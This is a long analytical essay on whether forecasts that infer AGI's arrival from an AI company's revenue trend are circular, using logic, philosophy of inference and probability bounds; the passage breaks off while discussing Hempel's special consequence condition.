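# Circularity in forecasts that infer one future event from another expected on trend

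## The argument and its parts

Forecasters often infer one future event from another they already expect. A town planner who expects the population to reach 50,000 by 2040 may conclude that the town will have a second waterworks by then, because one waterworks cannot supply that many people. The planner bases this conclusion on a population curve and a claim about how much water 50,000 people need, without having looked at the council's budget or any drawings.

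People have reasoned the same way about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, and critics have called that reasoning circular. An argument is circular if you have reason to accept one of its premises only if you already accept its conclusion. Critics could make the same objection to the planner's reasoning. Someone who doubts that the town will ever pay for a second waterworks should also doubt that 50,000 people will live there, and showing them the population curve again does not address that doubt.

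### The revenue argument

One argument of this kind, from 2026, starts with the revenue of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. That revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, to about $10 billion at the end of 2025, and might keep growing at the same rate. The other premise is that the leading AI company will be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AGI arrives. On this trend, Anthropic's revenue passes $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028, so AGI arrives between those dates.

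The starting figure is about right. Epoch AI researchers You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that Anthropic's revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. The blogger Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying in April 2026 that its revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and had since passed $30 billion. These figures are run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, typically by multiplying the latest month by twelve. If the run rate grew smoothly from $1 billion to $9 billion, Anthropic's actual revenue for 2025 was less than $4 billion.

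The two ends of the range from $100 billion to $10 trillion were chosen for different reasons. Ten trillion dollars is about a tenth of current world GDP. The author reasoned that if one company earned that much, the AI industry as a whole would probably be earning between half and all of current world GDP, and AGI would probably have arrived by then. This assumes that the leader takes only between a tenth and a fifth of the industry's revenue, which the author did not argue for. The lower end has a weaker basis. The author set it at $100 billion because AGI in 2026 seemed unlikely. But the assumed trend has revenue reaching $100 billion at the end of 2026, so the early edge of the window is a judgement about when AGI will arrive, converted into a revenue figure and then back into a date.

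The argument is appealing because a very loose guess about revenue gives a fairly tight guess about dates. If revenue starts at $10 billion and multiplies by *g* each year, it reaches *T* billion dollars after log(*T*/10) / log(*g*) years. With *g* at 10, an error of a factor of ten in the threshold moves the date by only one year, so revenue reaches the two ends of the range, which differ by a factor of a hundred, only two years apart.

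The window is that narrow entirely because of the growth rate. If revenue grows fivefold a year from the same start, the window runs from mid-2027 to spring 2030. If revenue doubles each year, which would still be remarkable for a company of this size, it runs from spring 2029 to the end of 2035.

The author took the argument seriously but did not fully believe it, because revenue growth would probably slow. The author found it hard to say when, and could imagine the trend continuing all the way to AGI. The author was more confident in the revenue range, because revenue tracks what AI does in the world fairly directly, whereas it is hard to know what amount of computing or what benchmark score corresponds to AGI.

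The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, shares the doubt about growth but has less confidence in revenue as a measure. In August 2026 it used revenue as one of three ways to estimate when a nearer milestone would arrive: an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group expected Anthropic's revenue growth to slow soon from a current rate that its median estimates put at five- to sevenfold a year. It gave the most weight to a different measure, how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because it found it easier to say what speed-up would mark the milestone than what revenue would.

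In the revenue argument, AGI exists once taking the AIs away would slow AI research and development more than taking the humans away would. Its author thought the argument worked for any reasonable definition of AGI. That is less obvious than it sounds, and one of the replies depended on whether it was true.

### The puppy

A reader objected that the reasoning "seems rather circular" and offered a parody. A puppy has doubled in size over the past few weeks, and on this trend it will outgrow Clifford, the enormous red dog of American children's books. Only some kind of mutant super-puppy could outgrow Clifford, so the puppy must be a mutant super-puppy.

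The inference from the puppy's size to a mutation is sound, but the forecast of its size is wrong, as the person who made the revenue argument said in reply. Forecasters use the term reference class for the set of past cases from which they estimate how often something happens. The reference class of puppies gives strong evidence that this one will stop growing. The AI forecast has support that the puppy forecast lacks, because people do everything in the economy now and AI could in principle do whatever people can. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to give a reason for thinking a particular premise is false.

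The critic granted the difference and agreed that one can argue for AGI on its own merits, but still objected to using the expected revenue as evidence for it. If trillions in revenue cannot come without AGI, any estimate of how likely the revenue is already includes an estimate of how likely AGI is. Someone who thinks that AGI is twenty years away will also think that the revenue is at least twenty years away. Telling that person that Anthropic is close to dominating the world economy will not persuade them, because they will reject that claim for the same reason. The critic said that a forecaster with evidence that revenue will climb so high should present it directly as evidence for AGI.

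The critic's second example was more ordinary. Uber's revenue grows by some percentage a year, so in some number of years it will reach a level possible only if half the world's population drives for Uber. Therefore, half the world's population will be driving for Uber. Most people who hear this will immediately reason in the opposite direction, that Uber's growth will slow because half the world will not be driving for it.

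Another reader thought that the definition of AGI was circular but the argument itself was sound. Without the word "AGI", the argument forecasts that Claude will be doing much of the economy's work within about two years if its revenue keeps growing at the present rate. The critic was happy with that edit. Whether the reader was right depends on how AGI is defined. If it just means AI that does a large share of the economy's work, then an AI company with $10 trillion in revenue has AGI more or less by definition, and the conclusion repeats the revenue forecast. On the author's own definition, a company with that revenue might not have AGI, because it could conceivably earn trillions from AI that handles law, medicine and bookkeeping while human researchers still contribute more than the AIs do to making better AI. The step from revenue to AGI is then a claim about the world that might be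 false.

### Backward and forward arguments

Let A be a precondition and B the dependent event, which cannot happen unless A does. In the revenue argument, A is AGI and B is an AI company with revenue of $10 trillion a year. A backward argument infers A from B. Its trend premise, that a measured trend will continue to a stated level or date, leads us to expect B. Its link premise is that B cannot happen without A. It concludes that A will happen, no later than B does. The revenue argument uses only the upper end of the range, because the $100 billion end does not support a claim of the form "not without AGI".

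A forward argument infers B from A. A familiar example is that there will be enough computing power for AGI by some date, and so there will be AGI. Here A is the computing power and B is AGI, which was A in the revenue example because the revenue depends on it. The trend premise is now about A, and the link premise, that B requires A, does not support the conclusion. Even if AGI requires a certain amount of computing power and that computing power will exist, AGI may also require ideas that nobody has had yet. The forward argument therefore needs a sufficiency premise, the further claim that B follows once A is in place.

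| | Backward argument | Forward argument |
|---|---|---|
| Trend premise | B will happen by a stated date | A will be in place by a stated date |
| Other premise | Link premise: B cannot happen without A | Sufficiency premise: once A is in place, B follows |
| Conclusion | A will happen, no later than B | B will happen |
| Example | Revenue will reach $10 trillion, which takes AGI, so AGI will arrive | There will be enough computing power for AGI, so AGI will arrive |

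Logicians describe the difference in terms of necessary and sufficient conditions. A is necessary for B if B cannot happen without A, and sufficient for B if A guarantees B. At a station where nobody can get through the gates without a ticket, a ticket is necessary for catching the 8:15 train but not sufficient, since the passenger may oversleep. If we know that a colleague will be on the 8:15, we can infer that she will have a ticket, but we cannot infer that she will be on the train just because she has a ticket.

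Defenders of the revenue argument also tend to believe the sufficiency claim, that a company that built AGI would soon be earning trillions. The backward argument does not need this claim, but a defender may be tempted to draw on it when asked why revenue should keep growing tenfold a year when the company is already among the largest in the world. If the defender answers that AGI will drive the growth, the trend premise depends on the conclusion, which gives the charge of circularity a specific basis. At least one sceptic thought that no other answer was available, since nobody would pay such sums for AI unless its capabilities had already changed radically.

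An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and it is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. For example, one could argue that every shop in the village closes on Sundays, the bakery is a shop in the village, and so the bakery closes on Sundays. This argument is valid even if the bakery opens on Sundays, but in that case its first premise is false and it is not sound. The backward argument and the puppy argument are both valid, but the puppy argument is not sound. The forward argument is valid with the sufficiency premise, but not if only the link premise takes its place.

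The argument's validity does not determine which way to reason from it. "B cannot happen without A" means the same as "if A does not happen, B will not happen either", and two people can accept this link but use it in opposite directions. One trusts the revenue trend and concludes that AGI is near. The other thinks AGI is far off and concludes that the trend will break, as most of us do with Uber. A sceptic in the 2026 debate already believed that the trend would break without AGI, and so saw no additional argument in the statement that an unbroken trend means AGI. Logic rules out only accepting both the trend and the link while denying AGI.

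### What the forecast is conditional on

Some of the disagreement goes away once we separate conditional forecasts, which concern what will happen if a stated condition holds, from unconditional ones, which concern simply what will happen. "If it rains on Saturday, the school will hold the fair indoors" can be close to certain even when "the school will hold the fair indoors on Saturday" is unlikely because dry weather is expected.

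One can use the tenfold trend conditionally. The blog post *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* starts from the same growth, which would take Anthropic to $1 trillion in revenue by the end of 2027. Its author sees no deep reason for the trend to continue, but supposes that it does and asks what else would have to be true. For instance, AI companies' computing power only about triples each year, so a company whose revenue rose tenfold would have to earn more than three times as much from each unit of computing. A reader can accept this reasoning without believing that revenue will reach $1 trillion. The AI Futures Project's dates are also conditional. Since August 2026, its forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown from, for example, government intervention.

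Many people who expect AGI to take decades could accept the conditional forecast "If an AI company's revenue reaches $10 trillion, AGI will have arrived by then." The trend premise, that revenue will reach $10 trillion by the end of 2028, turns it into the unconditional forecast "AGI will arrive by the end of 2028." Most of the dispute is therefore about that premise, although some people also doubt that $10 trillion in revenue would require AGI.

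The backward form is valid but could still be circular, like the argument "it will rain tomorrow, therefore it will rain tomorrow." Someone who doubts the conclusion needs independent support for each premise, meaning a reason to believe it that does not depend on accepting the conclusion. For the trend premise, that is a reason to expect the growth to last that does not assume AGI. For the link premise, it is evidence about how much AI could earn while still falling short of AGI. For the sufficiency premise, it is a reason to think that nothing else is needed once the precondition is in place.

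## Is the argument circular? What logic says

The forward argument is invalid without its sufficiency premise, because "A will happen" and "B cannot happen without A" can both be true even if B does not happen. For example, everyone could get all the computer chips they asked for and AGI could still not arrive. One possible case like this is enough to make the argument invalid, and the sufficiency premise rules out all such cases.

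Some forecasters hold both the link premise and the sufficiency premise, so they believe that either both A and B will happen or neither will. This is coherent, but it makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. Someone could use the growth of computing power to predict AGI, use AGI to predict enormous revenue, and then treat the predicted revenue as a further sign that AGI is coming. The last step adds no evidence, because the revenue forecast came from the AGI forecast.

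### Popper on trends

The philosopher of science Karl Popper distinguished conditional predictions ("if this, then that") from unconditional predictions, which he called prophecies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. Scientists do make prophecies, for example about eclipses, by combining conditional predictions with evidence that the conditions hold. This works for eclipses because the solar system is far from anything that might disturb it and its motions repeat. Popper thought that long-range prophecy needs a system of that sort, and that human society is nothing like one.

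The sufficiency premise is a conditional prediction, and the trend premise is the claim that its condition will hold. The forward argument therefore has the right form for an unconditional forecast, but both premises need support. For computing power and AGI, the sufficiency premise is harder to support, because nobody has yet seen any amount of computing power produce AGI.

Popper also thought that people confuse trends with laws. A law covers every case of a given kind, whereas a trend describes what has happened in one place over one period, and it lasts only while the conditions behind it last. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints his example from *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Marx had observed that societies accumulate more and more means of production, but Popper wrote that we should hardly expect this to continue in a population that is shrinking fast.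 He advised people to keep trying to imagine conditions under which a trend would disappear, and thought that those who believe in a trend are usually bad at this.

Anthropic's revenue could fall below its trend for several reasons. Rivals might cut their prices, chips might run short, customers might run out of tasks worth paying for, or AI might stop getting better. If revenue can't reach $10 trillion unless AI keeps improving until it is AGI, then AGI is a condition of the trend continuing that far. Anyone who relies on the trend that far out has to show that AGI will arrive, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

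Popper went further and argued that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge, and that since knowledge shapes history, nobody can predict the course of history either. This seems too strong, because it would rule out the forecast that AGI will take another twenty years as well as the forecast that it will arrive by 2028. It also does not obviously apply to someone who only gives odds. Hudelson, a defender of Marx, replied in 1980 that Popper had not ruled out laws of social development. Popper himself accepted that observing trends can be useful. His more modest claim, that a trend depends on conditions and that a forecaster should be able to name them, does not rely on the stronger one.

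### When the "if" drops out

Sometimes a conditional turns into a forecast without anyone having argued for its condition. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, found this in debates about the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement. Writers would begin a sentence with something that might be possible and end it by treating that thing as on its way and in need of a response. One of his examples begins with the reasonable remark that if we could conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. It ends with the accusation that anyone who doubts the research will succeed in time is complicit in murder.

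Nordmann thought that growth curves made it especially easy to overlook the "if" in a forecast. He cites the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. Patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the minutes, they might communicate at close to the speed of natural speech by 2020, assuming a similar rate of progress. The minutes gave no reason for the assumption. Nordmann also doubted that there was a trend to extend, because operating a speller by concentration might be a different achievement from conveying a thought, and progress at one need not lead to the other. There could be a similar gap between selling software that helps people do their jobs and selling software that replaces them.

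Nordmann contrasted the enhancement debate with the response to global warming. When people heard that the Netherlands would be under water within decades if current trends continued, they asked whether the trends would continue and whether anyone could stop them, rather than working out the ethics of life under water. He complained that people in the enhancement debate skipped those questions about the present, which the trend premise of the revenue argument also raises.

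Nordmann also complained about the burden of proof. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well turn out to be false. Nordmann took this to be an inference from "we cannot be certain" to "it is as likely as not". That reading is a bit harsh, since Bostrom concluded only that the possibility was important to consider. But the burden of proof matters in the revenue debate, where the argument's author said that anyone who rejects the trend premise needs a reason to expect the trend to fail. Someone who predicts that the growth will stop does need a reason, but someone who just hasn't seen enough evidence to believe in three more years of tenfold growth needs much less justification.

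In *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, Urueña (2022) summarises replies to Nordmann from several scholars of technology policy. Simone van der Burg answered that people use imagined futures to avoid making decisions blindly, and do not claim to know what will happen. Marianne Boenink similarly argued that carefully constructed scenarios show how many ways things could go. Cynthia Selin regretted that Nordmann had no background in futures studies, a field that examines the different uses of such exercises. Urueña agrees with Nordmann that treating anticipation as knowledge of what is coming can cause the problems he described, but thinks that this is only one of several kinds of anticipation.

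These replies seem right about scenarios. They would also cover the blog post about how hypothetical tenfold revenue growth would affect the price of computing. They do not help the revenue argument, because its conclusion is that AGI will in fact arrive by the end of 2028.

### Valid arguments can still be circular

The backward argument's conclusion follows from its two premises. There are four possibilities: AGI and the $10 trillion both happen, neither happens, only AGI happens, or only the revenue happens. The link premise rules out the revenue without AGI. The trend premise rules out both cases without the revenue. Only the first possibility remains, and it includes AGI.

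This also shows a problem with one version of the circularity charge. The critic in the 2026 debate said that any story in which B happens is already a story in which A happens. That is true, but something similar is true of every valid argument, because its conclusion is true in every possible story in which its premises are true. If this were enough to make an argument circular, all valid arguments would be circular.

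Some philosophers have made nearly that complaint. In *A System of Logic*, the Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill granted that every syllogism begs the question if we treat it as a proof of its conclusion. A standard example is "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is mortal." Nobody can be sure that all men are mortal while doubting that Socrates is mortal. *Do Syllogisms Commit the Petitio Principii?* (2014) finds the complaint in Sextus Empiricus, an ancient sceptic. According to the paper, the usual view is that Mill escaped the problem by treating "all men are mortal" as a rule for drawing inferences.

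Another answer, on the website Logic Museum, is that it depends on what the general premise means. It might be a summary of cases, meaning that someone has checked every man, Socrates included, and found them all mortal. In that case we learn nothing new from the syllogism. The same words might instead express a necessary connection between being human and being mortal. We could believe in that connection because of the way bodies age, without having heard of Socrates, and then we do learn something about him from the syllogism.

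Mill also discusses a definition by Richard Whately, an archbishop and logician. Under this definition, one way to beg the question is to use a premise that the audience would probably accept only as an inference from the conclusion. Whately's example is someone who argues that a history book is authentic because it records certain events, when the book is the only evidence for those events.

Philosophers still disagree about whether the fault lies in the arguer's reasons or in the argument. In a 1999 article, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong developed the view that an argument begs the question if the arguer's belief in a premise depends on believing the conclusion, or on the reasons for believing it. John Biro asks whether the premise comes after the conclusion in the order in which people can know things, regardless of who is arguing. Caravello lists Douglas Walton among philosophers who take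 a formal approach, but Walton's 1994 paper presents begging the question as a pragmatic fallacy, which we can judge only by how someone uses the argument in a dialogue.

On Sinnott-Armstrong's account, the revenue argument could be circular when one person gives it and not when another does. An analyst might expect the growth to last because she has seen what customers have agreed to buy, while an enthusiast might expect it to last because he is sure that AGI is coming soon. Both could give the same two premises, but only the enthusiast would be begging the question. On Biro's account, whether the argument is circular depends largely on when we ask. In 2029, an auditor could find that a company had earned $10 trillion before anyone had settled whether AGI existed, and could then use the link premise to infer that AGI existed. In 2026 the revenue is only a forecast, and it is much less clear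 that anyone could know about it before knowing whether AGI will arrive.

*Inference, Circularity, and Begging the Question* (McKeon, 2015) provides a practical check for circularity. One lists the premises a reader would have to accept, then the premises behind those, and sees whether the conclusion is among them. The enthusiast's premises are that revenue will keep growing because AI will become good enough to do most work, and that AI will become that good because AGI will arrive.

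Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen thought that giving a circular argument could be reasonable in special cases, such as when the listener has independent reasons for the premises but is not using them, though *On Reasonable Question-Begging Arguments* (2002) disputes this. An example might be a reader who knew about a huge backlog of orders but had never thought about what it implied. Even then, the reader would be persuaded by the backlog, and it would be simpler to mention that.

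### The twins

Philosophers who study transmission of justification ask whether evidence that supports a premise also supports the conclusion by way of that premise. Luca Moretti and Tommaso Piazza, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013), take their main examples from Crispin Wright. In one of them, Jones ate a large risotto of poisonous toadstools three hours ago. This is evidence for the premise that he has absorbed a lethal dose and, through that premise, for the conclusion that he will soon die.

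In Wright's other example, Jessica and Jocelyn are twins whom nobody can tell apart. You see a girl who looks just like Jessica, conclude that she is Jessica, and infer that she is not Jocelyn. The inference is valid, but her looks give you no reason to think that she is not Jocelyn, since Jocelyn looks the same. You could take her looks as evidence that she is Jessica only if you already had some other reason to rule out Jocelyn, such as knowing that Jocelyn is abroad. A passport with Jessica's name in it, however, would support the claim that she is Jessica even if you had no idea where Jocelyn was, and you could then properly infer that she is not Jocelyn.

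Wright's diagnosis starts from the fact that evidence often supports a claim only given certain background information. A boiling kettle is a sign that its contents are at about 100°C only if they are water and the kettle is not on top of a mountain. If the claim itself implies part of the background information, the evidence cannot support that part by way of the claim, because you needed that part before you could use the evidence.

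In the revenue argument, the evidence is three years of tenfold annual growth, the claim is that revenue will reach $10 trillion by the end of 2028, and the conclusion is that AGI will arrive by then. Suppose that AI short of AGI can never earn one company more than, say, $500 billion a year. Revenue might have grown tenfold a year to $10 billion whether AGI is close or far off, because $10 billion is well below that ceiling, so the past figures would look the same in both cases. To infer from them that revenue will pass $500 billion, a forecaster already needs a reason to think that AGI will arrive in time.

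The comparison is imperfect because Jessica and Jocelyn look exactly alike, whereas fast growth might be at least somewhat more common when AGI is near, for example because AI that is improving quickly attracts customers quickly. If so, the growth is some evidence for AGI. But it is then evidence about how fast AI is improving, and we can use it without forecasting $10 trillion.

Moretti and Piazza discuss a similar case. Someone sees Jones kick a ball between two white posts, infers that he has scored a goal, and from that infers that a game of soccer is taking place. The kick is good evidence of a game, but not because it shows that Jones scored. If the assistant referee had flagged him offside, there would have been no goal but just as much reason to think that there was a game. The critic of the revenue argument objected to the same kind of unnecessary intermediate step.

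Nicholas Silins argued in a 2005 paper, listed on PhilArchive, that the standard account of the twins is false, partly because its defenders neglect the difference between having a justification for a belief and basing the belief on it. Moretti and Piazza mention arguments that fit Wright's pattern but still seem to strengthen a person's existing support for the conclusion. They also report wide agreement that whether an argument transmits support is a different question from whether it can resolve someone's doubts, which varies with the audience. The dispute may not matter much for someone who doubts that AGI is near. They reject the background belief that would make the revenue figures a sign of $10 trillion, so the argument will not persuade them, whoever is right about transmission.

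### Four reasons to expect the revenue

A simple test for a hidden assumption is to suppose that A will not happen and see whether the reasons for expecting B still stand. The test should be applied to the reasons alone, with the link premise set aside. If the link premise is true and A will not happen, then B will not happen either, so in one sense no reason for B could pass.

Suppose you expect a colleague to be on the 8:15 train, which nobody can board without a ticket. If your reason is that she was going to buy a ticket this morning, you lose that reason once you assume she has no ticket. If your reason is that she has just phoned from her seat, you still have it under that assumption, but the two conflict, which is why the call is good evidence that she has a ticket. We can likewise assume that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2028 and look at four reasons someone might give for expecting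 $10 trillion by then.

**A fitted curve.** The past revenue figures would be the same either way, so in that sense the curve passes. But those figures don't determine how far to extend it. Revenue that grew tenfold a year for three years to reach $10 billion started at about $10 million. Reaching $10 trillion takes another thousandfold increase, so the pattern would have to continue over a further range as wide as the one observed so far. Everyone agrees that Anthropic made all its past sales without AGI, but the link premise implies that it would need AGI to make all the future ones.

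Past figures can also fit more than one pattern. The brain–computer speeds rose from 2 to 40 bits a minute in four years. If they had kept multiplying by twenty every four years, patients would have been spelling faster than people normally talk by about 2013. If they had instead kept rising by 38 bits a minute every four years, patients would have spelled about 22 letters a minute in 2020. Either could be called "a similar rate of progress". Three years of tenfold growth is better evidence of multiplication than two measurements are, but it is still not evidence about growth at levels a thousand times higher.

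**A reference class.** The records of other fast-growing companies also stay the same whether or not AGI arrives, so this reason passes the test easily. But it does not support the premise, because fast-growing companies tend to slow down and none has reached $10 trillion a year. A sceptic can grant the defender's reply, that AI could in principle do all the work that people do, and still think that this is decades away. To justify treating AI as an exception to this pattern in a forecast for 2028, the defender has to claim that AI will take over most of that work soon, which is very close to assuming A.

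Firms might move what they now spend on call centres, routine programming and paperwork to AI that falls well short of AGI. They could do this whether or not AGI ever arrives, so it is an independent reason to expect revenue growth. But if such spending could take a company all the way to $10 trillion, the link premise, that a company needs AGI to earn that much, would be false. A defender who keeps the link premise can therefore use this spending to explain growth only up to the point where AGI becomes necessary under that premise.

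The phone call from the train does not have this problem, because it is evidence that the colleague is on the train rather than an explanation of how she got on without a ticket. Similar evidence for revenue might be signed contracts worth trillions of dollars for 2028. A sceptic could assess these without first believing in AGI, but might question whether the customers understood what they were buying or could pay for it.

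Some people expect revenue to keep growing tenfold because they expect AGI. This reason disappears if we suppose there will be no AGI, and it is the one that makes the backward argument plainly circular. Other people's expectations are different because investors who expect AGI may invest heavily in AI, and their money will help the company grow for a while even if they are wrong.

None of the four gives the argument all the support it needs. The curve and the mechanism both give some support for near-term growth, but that support weakens or runs out before $10 trillion. The reference class is evidence against the trend. The expectation of AGI would support growth to $10 trillion, but relying on it begs the question. A good case for the trend premise, if there is one, probably has to come from signs like the contracts or from direct evidence that AI is improving fast enough. We could use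 that direct evidence to argue for AGI without the trend premise.

### What the word "AGI" hides

The reader who blamed the definition of AGI rather than the argument had a point. Replacing "AGI" with different descriptions shows how far that point holds.

If "AGI" means AI that earns a company trillions of dollars a year, the link premise becomes "no company can earn $10 trillion a year from AI without AI that earns it trillions of dollars a year". This is true by definition, so it adds no information.

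The link premise is slightly doubtful even if the definition is "AI that does a large share of the economy's work". A company with no competitors might conceivably take in $10 trillion by charging enormous prices for a few things that everyone needs. The premise is more doubtful under the author's own definition, which is about AI research.

The closer the definition of AGI is to "whatever would earn that much", the safer the link premise and the less we learn from the conclusion. Changing the definition partway through is also a mistake, though not strictly circularity. Someone could defend the link premise using the revenue definition, on which it is obvious, and then announce that AGI is near, expecting the audience to think of machines that run their own research. Even if the argument works for any reasonable definition, as its author thought, it has to keep the same definition throughout.

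The reader's version, which avoided the word, described only what Claude will do if revenue keeps growing as it has. An unconditional forecast also needs the premise that revenue will keep growing. The reader was therefore right that the definition can make the argument look more circular than it is, but a better definition gives no reason to believe the trend will continue.

### The doubter's argument

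Someone who thinks AGI is far away can use the same link premise to make an equally valid argument in reverse, concluding that revenue will not reach $10 trillion by the end of 2028.

A doubter's argument can be circular in the same way as an enthusiast's. Suppose a doubter says that growth will stop because AGI is decades away, and that AGI is decades away because the AI boom is bound to run out of money. The doubter needs a reason to think AGI is far off that doesn't already assume revenue will stall, such as evidence about tasks that AI still cannot learn to do. The test also works in reverse, by assuming that revenue will reach $10 trillion and checking whether the reason for doubting AGI still stands. Unlike a prediction that customers will stop paying, evidence about what AI cannot do would still stand.

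Accepting the link premise also commits the doubter to a limit on revenue growth. Someone who accepts it and expects AGI at the end of 2045 must expect Anthropic's revenue to stay below $10 trillion until then. Starting from $10 billion at the end of 2025, revenue can grow by no more than about 41 percent a year on average. If it grows tenfold in 2026, the limit for the remaining nineteen years falls to about 27 percent a year. If it grows tenfold again in 2027, the limit falls to about 14 percent.

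Those rates are not absurd for a very large company, so a doubter could maintain their position for a while. But with each further year on the trend, they would have to expect a sharper slowdown afterwards. At some point they might prefer to give up the link premise and say that a company can earn $10 trillion from AI that is still not AGI.

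## What probability theory allows

Few people who doubt that AGI will arrive soon are certain that it won't. A doubter might give AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and an AI company a 10 percent chance of earning $10 trillion a year by then. Probability theory limits which pairs of such probabilities a person can consistently hold, and how far news about one event should change the forecast of the other.

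### The ceiling and the floor

Write P(A) for the probability of A, and P(B | A) for the probability of B if A happens. B can happen alongside A or without it, so

P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B without A).

If B cannot happen without A, the last term is zero. The other term is the chance that A happens multiplied by the chance that B happens if A does:

P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A).

The doubter above thinks that if AGI arrived in time, there would be an even chance of one company earning that much, so a 20 percent chance of AGI arriving in time gives a 10 percent chance of those earnings. Since P(B | A) cannot be more than 1, P(B) cannot be more than P(A).

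If event B requires event A, the probability of A sets only an upper limit on the probability of B. If there is a 95 percent chance that the computing power AGI requires will exist by some date, the chance of AGI by then is at most 95 percent, which rules out almost nothing. If that much computing power has only a one in ten chance of leading to AGI in time, the chance of AGI is 9.5 percent. A forward argument from A to B therefore relies on the sufficiency premise, which amounts to the claim that P(B | A) is close to 1.

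A backward argument is more useful because it sets a lower bound on the probability of A. Anyone who gives a 60 percent chance to a company earning $10 trillion must give AGI at least 60 percent. The right figure for AGI could be much higher, because competition might keep any one company from earning that much even if AGI arrives.

The bound applies only if both events have the same deadline. A forecaster who gives the revenue a 50% chance by 2035 must give AGI at least a 50% chance by 2035. People sometimes violate this bound when asked about the two events separately.

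### When the link is only probable

Some people doubt that a company would need AGI to earn $10 trillion. They can still use the revenue to set a floor under AGI, though a lower one. A can also happen in two ways:

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A without B).

The chance of A is at least the chance that A and B both happen, so P(A) ≥ P(A | B) × P(B). Suppose the revenue (B) has a 30 percent chance, and if it comes there is an 80 percent chance that AGI (A) will have arrived. The chance of AGI is then at least 0.8 × 30 = 24 percent. It could be as high as 94 percent, if AGI also arrives in all of the 70 percent of cases where the revenue falls short. Because the link is only 80 percent, the revenue can also be more likely than AGI. Someone who gives AGI a 20 percent chance can give the revenue up to 25 percent.

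Another, less obvious weakness of a probable link is that the 80 percent partly reflects an opinion about how likely AGI is. Two forecasters might agree that revenue has a 50 percent chance of reaching $10 trillion if AGI arrives and a 2 percent chance if it doesn't. If the first gives AGI a 20 percent chance, she should expect AGI and the revenue to arrive together with 10 percent probability, and the revenue to arrive without AGI with 1.6 percent probability. On learning that the revenue had arrived, she would be 86 percent confident of AGI. If the second gives AGI only a 2 percent chance, his two figures are 1 percent and almost 2 percent. He would then be 34 percent confident of AGI, and would think it more likely that lesser AI had turned out to be surprisingly lucrative.

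An enthusiast who presents an 80 percent chance of AGI, given the revenue, as common ground with a skeptic may already have assumed part of the conclusion. This problem does not arise if the revenue would be impossible without AGI, because both forecasters would then be certain of AGI once they saw the revenue.

### Two forecasts that cannot both stand

Suppose the doubter, who gives the revenue a 10 percent chance, meets an analyst who has fitted a curve to past revenue and gets a 50 percent chance of $10 trillion by the end of 2028. Both accept the strict link. The doubter cannot adopt the analyst's 50 percent and still give AGI a 20 percent chance, because the revenue would then be more likely than AGI, its precondition.

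She could raise her probability of AGI to 50 percent, but then she would have to be certain that AGI would bring the revenue. If she still thinks AGI would bring it only half the time, she would have to be certain of AGI. She could also choose values in between, such as 70 percent for AGI and about 71 percent for the revenue if AGI arrives. Alternatively, the analyst could lower his revenue forecast to 20 percent or less. Or they could both drop the assumption that a company can earn that much only if AGI has arrived. With AGI at 20 percent and the revenue at 50 percent, AGI could then have arrived in at most 40 percent of the cases where a company earns that much.

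The bound doesn't determine which of these repairs is right, so the choice depends on the reasons behind each number. The analyst may never have considered what it would take for the growth to continue, and the doubter may have paid too little attention to how fast the money is coming in. The doubter should revise her number more if curves like his usually continue and her 20 percent was a guess, while the analyst should revise his more if such curves usually flatten.

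### Counting the growth twice

People can treat the growth so far as evidence about AGI, but not the $10 trillion, which nobody has observed. Suppose the doubter considers 100 equally likely futures, with AGI arriving by the end of 2028 in 20 of them, and growth as fast as this year's would occur in 60 percent of the futures with AGI and 30 percent of those without it. These percentages are invented, and only the ratio between them matters. This year's growth then leaves 12 futures with AGI and 24 without, so the doubter should raise the probability of AGI from 20 percent to 12 in 36, or 33 percent.

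Her revenue forecast also rises. If AGI would still bring the revenue half the time, 6 of the 36 remaining futures include the revenue, so its chance rises from 10 percent to about 17 percent.

The doubter's 33 percent estimate for AGI already takes this year's growth into account. The higher revenue forecast came from the same growth, so it gives him no reason to raise that estimate. An enthusiast might argue that $10 trillion in revenue now looks more likely, that it would take AGI, and that AGI must therefore be more likely than 33 percent. If he treats the expected milestone as new evidence, as strong as the growth itself, he keeps 60 percent of the 12 futures with AGI and 30 percent of the 24 without it. That leaves 7.2 of each, or a 50 percent chance of AGI. The same reasoning would let him count the growth a third time and reach 67 percent.

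New evidence could justify raising the probability of AGI again. For example, customers might sign enormous contracts for 2028. If such contracts were twice as likely when AGI is on the way as when it isn't, even among futures that include this year's growth, a probability of 50 percent would be right. The same caution applies when two forecasting methods agree but both draw on the same figures.

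Evidence for one claim usually gives weaker support to the claims inferred from it. *Dwindling Confirmation* (Shogenji and Roche 2014) proves that support shrinks as a chain of claims gets longer, if the evidence affects each later claim only through the one before it. In the example, the growth affects the revenue forecast only through AGI. It raises the probability of AGI by 13 percentage points and the probability of the revenue by less than 7. The paper also applies the result to testimony, where the chain might run from a witness to someone who repeats what the witness said.

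### Evidence for the revenue that is not evidence for AGI

The critic in the 2026 debate warned against double counting and went further, claiming that any evidence for the revenue must also be evidence for AGI, because the revenue could come about only through AGI.

The philosopher Carl Hempel proposed a general rule of this kind in 1945, the special consequence condition. Under this rule, evidence that confirms a hypothesis also confirms anything the hypothesis logically implies (discussed in Huber 2007, *Hempel's Logic of Confirmation*). Under the strict link, $10 trillion in revenue implies AGI, so by Hempel's rule any evidence for the revenue would also be evidence for AGI.

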